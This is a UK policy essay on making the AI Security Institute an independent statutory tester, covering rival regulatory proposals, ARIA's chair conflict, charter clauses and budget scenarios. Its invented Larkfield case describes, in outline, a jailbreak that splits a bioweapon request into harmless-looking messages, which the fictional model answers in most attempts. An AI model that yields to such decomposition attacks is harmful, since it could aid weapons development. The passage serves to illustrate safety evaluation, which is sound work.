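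The ban on AI that improves AI would be harder to fix. AISI's directors told Burnham in November 2026 that companies were already using AI to build their next models, so on its first day as a regulator AISI would have to forbid something its main partners do routinely. ControlAI would reply that this practice is the danger and that regulators should not avoid a rule because it is unpopular. The directors' letter makes that reply more persuasive than when ControlAI wrote its paper, but leaves open how a British body could enforce the ban in California.

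The government's January 2025 promise, which ControlAI cites in support, concerned only AISI's legal basis. A statutory body could have powers as limited as the National Data Guardian's, so the promise is not evidence that ministers had accepted licensing or bans. ControlAI's proposed regulator would have sat under DSIT, which no longer exists. The paper calls the regulator independent but doesn't explain what the department's ministers could tell it to do.

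*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a less rigid model, in which a "flexible, principles-based regulator" would oversee the most advanced AI development. An Act would state the results that companies must achieve, such as keeping severe risks low, and the regulator would decide over time what that requires. The regulator would cover the stage before anyone uses a model, which is mostly outside the scope of Britain's existing regulators.

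Flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months. A detailed rule about the size of training runs could be out of date before Parliament passed it. The objection is that companies would not know exactly what the law required, and that ministers or lobbyists could more easily influence a regulator with this much discretion. Published guidance would help with the uncertainty. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and the European Union's power to shape markets.

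In 2019 ministers proposed a new regulator for harmful material online, but they later gave the powers to Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telephones. The "last resort" rule also encourages ministers to use an existing body rather than create one. If AISI became a statutory body, a future government that needed an AI regulator would be tempted to give the powers to AISI in the same way, even if Parliament had created it only to test AI.

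Two parliamentary committees have also called for stronger controls. One is the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. That body's remit would include harms that Kyle took away from AISI in 2025 and many companies that AISI has never dealt with.

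The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report on frontier models, dated 18 November 2026, comes closest to proposing a division of labour. In October the committee took evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then from AISI and senior officials. It concluded that voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff had made AISI's work possible, and that the government must protect and strengthen both.

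The committee also wanted the government to close all ten gaps it had found. That would mean legal access to models, compulsory reporting of incidents, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt a release. It proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. In its report, the committee described AISI as "not a regulator" and wanted to preserve the institute's voluntary relationships with companies, which suggests that another body would hold the power to punish and AISI would provide technical expertise.

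A separate regulator would fix the weakness that ControlAI identified without asking AISI to issue fines. But the two organisations would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. A small regulator that commissioned its technical work from AISI would need fewer specialists, though AISI would then need enough staff to serve it. The regulator might also have to wait for AISI's advice before it could act. On the general problem of speed, the committee said that regulation must become more flexible.

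### Where the government stands

The government has not adopted any of these proposals. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd answered for the government by describing AISI's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". In April 2026, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that AISI's role was to build evidence about risks and inform government decisions.

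By October 2026, however, the government was struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Four days after that report, Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

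Narayan opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four inspectors. He used the story to argue for expert institutions as well as laws. The example fits AISI awkwardly. The inspectors were useful because they enforced existing laws. AISI has far more expertise than they had, but there is no equivalent law for it or anyone else to enforce.

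On 30 November, Burnham proposed independent checks on developers as the start of an international conversation. He did not say which British body would do the checking, or whether its members would answer to ministers. An independent AISI, a private evaluator or a new regulator would all suit the principle well. Ministers have therefore left the choice open, and anyone proposing a new status for AISI cannot assume that the government still intends to keep its January 2025 promise.

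### Whether a tester can punish companies and keep their help

The proposals disagree mainly about whether companies would stop helping AISI if it could punish them. The Tony Blair Institute predicted that they would, but gave no example of a tester that gained powers and lost trust. The prediction is still plausible, because AISI needs more from a developer than a copy of the model. Its testers benefit when the company's engineers turn off filters, explain strange results and mention weaknesses they already know about. An Act can require a company to hand over a model and documents, but it is much harder to require engineers to be frank. If AISI could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to read every message to its testers before it was sent.

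Medicines regulation is the strongest counterexample. Drug companies give regulators enormous amounts of data, including evidence of side effects, even though the regulators can refuse to let them sell the product. They do it because they cannot reach patients without approval. A regulator with power over companies can therefore get their cooperation when it controls something they badly need.

American AI developers value permission to sell in Britain, but British sales are a small part of their business. A regulator in London would therefore have less to threaten them with than one in Washington, which could probably threaten developers and still keep their help. The European Union is trying the combined approach in a larger market. Its AI Act lets the European Commission both evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. It is too early to tell whether the power to fine has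 made companies less open.

AISI's lack of powers has not guaranteed cooperation either. It lost early access to new models in September 2026 even though it had never threatened anyone. Developers' cooperation may depend more on the US government and on commercial timing than on whether AISI can penalise them. If so, keeping AISI without powers does less to secure cooperation than supporters of that approach think.

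Giving the powers to a separate regulator would not fully solve the problem. If AISI passed on everything it learned, developers would soon treat it as the regulator's inspector. If it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests, and AISI might withhold evidence of a serious danger that only the regulator could stop. The two bodies would need a published rule on what AISI passes on, which developers could read before sharing a model. For example, AISI could pass on its overall conclusions and any finding of severe danger but keep the engineers' informal comments to itself.

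Developers already face a mild version of this. AISI belongs to a government that could legislate against them, and they can't be certain that anything they tell it will be kept from ministers. With a clear rule, they might know better than they do today where their information would go.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way to attach some consequences to failed checks without creating a new regulator. AISI would help to set the standard that private evaluators must meet before they check AI used in power stations and other critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories and inspection firms, would then decide which evaluators qualified. A developer that failed a check could lose a contract, but the evaluator would make that judgement, not AISI. This would work for AI being bought in Britain, but it would not stop a company in another country from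 releasing a dangerous model to everyone.

The limited evidence on cooperation by itself supports only a cautious preference for keeping testing and regulation separate. Ministers' accountability is a stronger reason to separate them. A decision to ban a model could lead to job losses, damage relations with Washington and deny doctors a useful tool. An elected government will want a say in that decision, and should have one according to both Gould's principles and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A regulator that makes such decisions therefore has a weaker case for independence than a tester that reports what a model can do. If Parliament gave AISI both jobs, ministers would have a good reason to control a body whose findings they are not supposed to influence.

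### The research agency and its chair

ARIA, a research funder with its own Act, is the closest British comparison for a statutory AISI. It is a recent scientific body that depends on scarce specialists, and it shared a sponsor department with AISI until July 2026. Parliament designed it to take risks that ministers would find uncomfortable.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 makes ARIA a separate legal person outside the Crown. Ministers fund it and can give it directions on grounds of national security, but they have no general power to tell it which research to support. Once ten years have passed since the Act became law, they can also dissolve ARIA by regulations, which is quicker than passing another Act. The ten-year wait gives ARIA's researchers an unusual amount of time, since ambitious projects often look like failures for years.

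Parts of this design would serve AISI badly. Almost everything AISI does concerns national security, so ministers could use the national security power of direction over most of its work, though they would seldom have reason to use it at ARIA. ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act spares it some administration, but the same exemption at AISI would make it harder for people to find out whether anyone had put pressure on a tester. And no committee of MPs can veto ministers' choice of ARIA's chair, whereas the Treasury Committee has that power at the OBR.

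ARIA's chair became a problem in 2026, when Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep his ARIA post. As Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, he would handle the company's dealings with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

The government knew about the conflict and believed it could manage it. In a letter to Onwurah, the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) wrote that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior official. Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

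Those safeguards lasted less than a week after Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Onwurah wrote to the AI minister two days later, and on 6 September Clifford decided to resign. Stan notes that the Guardian described him as forced out by senior MPs, while Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that the committee's chair still thought "questions remain". There is no evidence that Clifford misused his position. The department may have been right that the safeguards would work, but it had agreed them in private, and they did not satisfy the MPs who found out about them afterwards.

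McDonald let Clifford stay under tighter rules until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying these rules, and it could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time. McDonald also asked officials to look at how the department could better handle conflicts of interest.

None of ARIA's legal protections against ministers addressed this problem. If anything, ARIA's independence from ministers made the department's supervision more important, because the department was the only outside body that had examined the conflict before Clifford's new job became public. A wholly independent ARIA might have left the decision to its own board, whose chair had the conflict.

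In a letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah asked whether any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal, which means keeping someone out of particular decisions. McDonald's reply did not answer that question directly. Recusal was at least workable at ARIA, because a chair who stayed out of decisions about AI could still oversee research on the climate or the brain. AISI has no such unrelated work. Anthropic benefits from a good result for Claude or a bad one for GPT-6, so a chair it employed would have to stay out of nearly every decision. If AISI copied the ban on partnerships that ARIA followed that autumn, it would also have to stop testing Claude.

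## Writing the terms, with a worked example

A minister's promise that AISI will act independently matters only if it settles what happens when a test result embarrasses somebody, a post falls vacant or the budget is due. Ministers could put these terms in a charter, a published statement of how they will treat AISI. Unlike the OBR's Charter, which rests on an Act, this one would have no legal force. Parliament could later put most of the terms into law.

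### Nine clauses to settle

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AISI supports the government's aims for AI | AISI tests frontier models and reports on their dangers; ministers give 28 days' public notice of any change | Ministers add or remove tasks by press release |
| Discretion over methods | AISI agrees its testing programme with ministers | Ministers and MPs can request a test, but AISI decides | AISI drops a planned test without explanation |
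| Access to models | Developers share each model if they wish | Standing agreements cover every major release, backed by a legal right | A major model goes on sale before AISI has seen it |
| Publication and redactions | AISI publishes what it considers suitable | AISI publishes its conclusion by a set date and can remove details only on listed grounds | A report appears late, just after an announcement it could have spoiled |
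| Appointment and dismissal | The minister consults MPs | MPs must consent, and the minister has three months to nominate someone | A post stays vacant, or a leader departs soon after an unwelcome finding |
| Funding settlement | Ministers set the budget each year | AISI always knows its minimum budget for the next three years | The budget falls after an unwelcome finding |
| Pay and clearance | Standard government rules apply | AISI sets pay within its total budget, and only vetting officials can withdraw clearance | Researchers leave faster than AISI can replace them |
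| Contact with ministers and developers | AISI lists formal meetings once a year | AISI logs every approach from a minister's office or a developer's senior staff | A journalist learns of a call that is missing from the log |
| Outside review | AISI chooses its reviewer | Someone else appoints a reviewer with security clearance every year | The review is late or covers only published work |

Each of these signs gives MPs a date and a decision to ask about, which they lack when ministers influence AISI privately. The signs don't prove interference. For example, a post can stay vacant because the best candidate turned it down.

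The purpose clause should leave ministers free to disagree with AISI. In 2010 the government kept the right to reject the OBR's forecasts, and HM Treasury accepted that ministers would then have to explain why to Parliament. A similar rule would let a minister decide that a model's benefits outweigh a danger AISI has found, but not hide the finding.

Ministers could still request tests from a body that chooses its own methods. The Chancellor and the Treasury Committee can both request analysis from the OBR, but the OBR decides what to analyse. If Kyle had had to request tests of models of any origin in 2025, rather than order them, AISI would probably have agreed. AISI could also publish a broad plan each year, naming subjects such as hacking or biology without revealing the questions, so that people would notice if a test were dropped.

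A debate in Washington about a new American standards body offers a useful comparison on access. Nguyen and Tabassi, both former US government AI officials, and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant evaluators access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. The three want companies to promise several years of funding and access together, including access to systems used only internally, so that companies cannot quietly withdraw either. AISI should not take developers' money, but it could ask for access agreements that last as long as its own funding settlement.

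Those agreements should also specify how early AISI gets access to a model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 that developers submit models to the American body up to 30 days before release. A month would often give testers time to find a fault, wait for a repair and test again.

The publication clause needs different rules for different readers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels: ratings that anyone can read, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do. They would define the levels before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. AISI should also mark each redaction in its reports and say who asked for it and on what grounds. Byrne's complaint to Burnham about Anthropic's redactions concerned a developer's choices, but readers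 of an AISI report would need to know whether a developer or a minister had made the cut.

A veto over appointments requires careful drafting. The Treasury Committee warned in 2010 that a badly written clause could let the courts examine Parliament's proceedings. An Act for AISI would also have to name the committee that holds the veto and provide for a successor committee if the House of Commons reorganised its committees. The committee could judge candidates by the two standards that the Treasury Committee chose for the OBR's leaders, personal independence and professional competence. It couldn't consent to a candidate until the minister named one, so a deputy should take over automatically when a post falls vacant.

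Withdrawing a director's security clearance could become a way to get round the rules on dismissal. Without it, the director could not read much of AISI's work and would soon have to leave, even if MPs had refused to consent to a dismissal. Vetting officials must be able to act on a real security concern, but they should have to give their reasons to AISI's non-executive members, who would need clearance themselves.

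The funding clause should give MPs time to object. In 2010 the Treasury Committee asked to see the OBR's budget, with the OBR's own memorandum, at least six weeks before the Treasury presented its estimate to Parliament. The Treasury promised only to send the memorandum by the day the estimate was published. Six weeks' notice would be more useful to AISI than a fuller explanation after the decision.

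The National Audit Office has already written a decent checklist for outside review. When it examined the interim OBR in June 2010, it asked six questions, which HM Treasury's response reproduces. It asked whether the forecasters had full discretion over their judgements, unrestricted access to data and enough resources. It also asked whether they challenged what officials told them, reached their own view regardless of what ministers thought, and controlled the content and release of their reports. AISI would fail the access question today, because developers decide what it sees. It would probably fail the question about reports too, because ministers have the final say.

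### An invented case

In this fictional example, Larkfield, an American AI developer with British customers, plans to release a model in two weeks. Ministers are negotiating with it over a £2 billion data centre in the north of England, which they hope to announce on the Thursday before the release. AISI then finds a serious fault in the model's safeguards.

The table gives the rules under four designs. The charter and both Acts contain the strong versions of the clauses above, except that only the last design includes a legal right of access.

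| | Present arrangement | Present arrangement with a charter | Statutory NDPB without access powers | Statutory NDPB with access powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the finding early? | Larkfield, security officials and ministers | The same people, and an outside adviser with clearance | Larkfield, security officials, ministers and AISI's non-executives | Larkfield, security officials, ministers and AISI's non-executives |
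| Who can delay publication? | Ministers, for any lawful reason | Ministers, who have promised to publish their reasons | Security officials, for 30 days at a time | Security officials, for 30 days at a time |
| What can Larkfield withhold? | Anything | Anything | Anything | Informal help, and models it does not offer in Britain |
| Who can cut next year's budget? | Ministers | Ministers, if they break a published promise | Ministers, once the years already settled run out | Ministers, once the years already settled run out |

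On day 1, a Monday, a tester splits a request for help with a biological weapon into several harmless-looking messages. The model should refuse, but it gives useful answers in 14 of 20 attempts.

On Tuesday, day 2, a colleague repeats the test and gets much the same result. Under every design, AISI tells Larkfield at once, because only Larkfield can repair the fault. It also tells security officials and the AI minister, who may need to prepare for the model's release. AISI should not publish the method yet, because it might work on models that Larkfield already sells.

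On Thursday, day 4, Larkfield promises to add a filter before the release and asks AISI to say nothing until then. The request is fair, but Larkfield's chief executive also phones the AI minister and mentions the data centre. A real minister could have a role in both AISI and the data centre deal. In September 2026, Onwurah addressed a House of Commons letter to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office, which runs AISI, and the business department, which would probably be involved in such a deal.

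Day 5, Friday. The minister's office asks AISI to publish nothing about the model until the end of the month.

Under the present arrangement, the directors can argue but the minister decides. AISI's staff could complain to the Civil Service Commission if someone told them to mislead the public, but a request to keep quiet for a few weeks might not be grounds for a complaint. People outside government will probably never hear of the call unless somebody leaks it.

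With a charter, the directors log the call and ask whether the minister is formally delaying publication. The minister has promised to publish a reason for any formal delay. Few ministers would want to say publicly that they were protecting an investment announcement, so the office probably drops the request. A more determined minister could describe the delay as a security matter or break the promise, and AISI could not go to court to enforce it.

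Under either Act, AISI logs the call and declines. The minister can still ask security officials to delay publication, but those officials must take responsibility for the decision and renew it after 30 days. The non-executives have seen the finding and can tell MPs if they think the officials are doing the minister a favour.

On Monday, day 8, AISI asks for the repaired model. Larkfield replies that its engineers are too busy and sends a written description of the new filter.

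At this point the present arrangement could work better than an Act without access powers. A minister who takes the danger seriously can refuse Larkfield a joint announcement until AISI has tested the repair. With £2 billion and a ministerial visit at stake, Larkfield might hand over the model the next morning. An independent AISI could ask the minister to do the same, but the minister might be less willing to risk the deal for a body they don't run.

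With access powers, AISI instead sends a legal notice demanding the repaired model within two working days. A separate regulator can fine Larkfield if it refuses. The model arrives on Wednesday with a letter from Larkfield's lawyers asking AISI to direct all questions to them. AISI can test the filter, but the engineers no longer explain how it works.

On Thursday, day 11, ministers announce the data centre. None of the four designs prevents this, and there is no reason they should. Under each of them, the ministers praising Larkfield may know about the fault.

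On Monday, day 15, Larkfield releases the model. AISI cannot stop the release under any of the designs, because a right to see a model does not include the power to block it.

Suppose nobody used the deal to obtain the repaired model. Under the present arrangement, AISI publishes nothing that day, and customers cannot tell whether it found a fault, found none or never looked. Under a charter that ministers have respected, or an Act without access powers, AISI announces that it found a serious weakness and has not been able to check Larkfield's repair. The announcement could be unfair to Larkfield if the filter works, but Larkfield could have avoided it by sharing the model.

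With access powers, AISI has spent three days testing the repair. It reports that the attack now succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, down from 14, and says Larkfield should do more. This is by far the most useful result for a hospital or bank deciding whether to use the model.

In this case, a charter works as well as an Act unless the minister is willing to break a public promise. Access powers matter even when every minister behaves well, but only if British law applies to the model and no American order stops Larkfield from sharing it.

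### The budget after the finding

Larkfield might then delay the data centre, and an angry minister might look for savings at AISI. A one-fifth cut would reduce AISI's budget from its original settlement of £60 million a year to £48 million. The £12 million lost each year would pay for more than 60 researchers at the top of its pay scale.

How soon the cut takes effect depends on the settlement. With a one-year settlement, the minister can impose it the following year. With a fixed four-year settlement, the minister must wait until the four years end, so AISI is protected for longer if the finding appears early in the period. With a rolling settlement, ministers add another year each year, so AISI always knows its budget for the next three years. The table shows AISI's total budget over the three years after the finding.

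| Finding appears in | One-year settlement | Fixed four-year settlement | Rolling three-year settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £144 million | £180 million | £180 million |
| Year 2 | £144 million | £168 million | £180 million |
| Year 3 | £144 million | £156 million | £180 million |
| Year 4 | £144 million | £144 million | £180 million |

If the finding is equally likely to appear in any of the four years, the fixed settlement gives AISI an average of £18 million more than annual budgeting over the three years after the finding, and the rolling settlement gives it £36 million more. The fixed settlement therefore provides about half as much protection. It provides none in its final year, when AISI's leaders will be negotiating the next settlement and have the most reason to avoid annoying ministers.

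These sums assume that ministers honour the settlement. AISI already has a four-year settlement, but its former department called the figures only a guide. A minister could also withhold some of the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 without cutting the £60 million. The funding clause should therefore set a minimum for AISI's whole budget, so that ministers can add money if testing becomes more expensive.

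### First a charter

Ministers could start before Parliament legislates, as they did with the OBR in 2010. Some of the OBR's protections also began before its Act. HM Treasury records that the Chancellor gave the Treasury Committee an effective veto over the OBR's first permanent leaders before any legislation was in place. The National Audit Office also checked the interim office's independence while it was inside the Treasury, and concluded that the forecasters had reached their key assumptions independently.

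A charter for AISI could deliver a good deal without legislation:

- a fixed purpose, and a promise that ministers will request tests but not order or forbid them
- a statement after each major release on whether AISI had enough access
- publication dates, with marked redactions
- a log of contacts with ministers and developers
- a separate line for AISI in the Cabinet Office's estimate, with a rolling budget
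- a yearly review, perhaps starting with the National Audit Office's six questions

Ministers could also give MPs an informal veto over AISI's chair and vice-chair. A veto over the director would be harder to arrange. If the director is a civil servant, the post must normally be filled on merit through open competition, which is hard to reconcile with a vote by politicians. Until an Act created a different kind of post, it would be safer for MPs to hold a hearing without a veto. Letters of appointment could set terms on owning shares in AI companies and taking later jobs at developers, much as the OBR's first leaders were told in their letters to avoid controversial political activity.

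The Prime Minister could strengthen the charter by adding a line to the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers, requiring them to respect AISI's findings. The Treasury Committee proposed such a line for the OBR in 2010, and the government said it would consider the proposal. Because the Prime Minister enforces the code, the line would restrain most ministers but do little if the pressure came from Downing Street.

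Ministers could publish a draft charter with their reply to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report on AI safety, and ask the committee to comment. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so this reply is due around 18 January 2027.

The most ordinary obstacle is that officials are busy. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 11 September that some parts of the technology department still had no new home, seven weeks after Burnham broke it up. AISI has one, but the people who would write its charter may still be sorting out pay systems and responsibilities. Developers could also delay the charter by refusing to sign standing agreements. If they do, ministers should publish the rest of it anyway, since most of it concerns ministers' own conduct.

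A charter that worked well could also become an excuse for never legislating, so it could commit ministers to introduce a Bill within 18 months or explain to Parliament why they had not. That promise would be no more binding than the others, but MPs would know when to ask about it. Ministers could make AISI an executive agency in the meantime, though this would put its staff through two reorganisations for little gain in independence.

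### Then a statute

The legislation should be split into two Bills, because each would face different opposition. The first, a short Bill on AISI's status, would give it separate legal personality, non-executive members, discretion over its methods and a duty to publish. It would also give MPs a veto, and would place no duty on any company. A second Bill could later give AISI a right to see models.

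The present government seems unlikely to introduce the access Bill soon. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a legal requirement for independent testing, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

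Reynolds's warning is plausible, because a developer that disliked the law could release a model elsewhere first. But the lack of such a law did not protect AISI's access in September 2026. His argument also does not apply to a Bill that only changes AISI's relationship with ministers. The risk is that ministers will treat the two Bills as one, as they did in 2024, and drop both.

Ministers might save time by adding AISI's status to a Bill already going through Parliament, but amendments have to fall within the Bill's scope. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers data centres, IT providers and essential services such as energy and water. A clause creating an independent AI tester might fall outside that scope. A separate Bill would compete with other business for time in Parliament, and a new Prime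 Minister might not want to use that time on AISI.

The charter would help settle whether the access Bill is needed. Hassabis similarly proposes that developers take part in the American body's reviews voluntarily until the process has proved itself, and that review then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. After a year or so, AISI's statements would show Parliament which models the institute had seen in time and which it had not. If developers had shared nearly all of them, there would be little reason to risk the quarrel that Reynolds fears. If several had refused for commercial reasons, MPs would have good evidence for a legal right of access. Refusals caused by the US government should be counted separately, because a British Act would probably not have prevented them.
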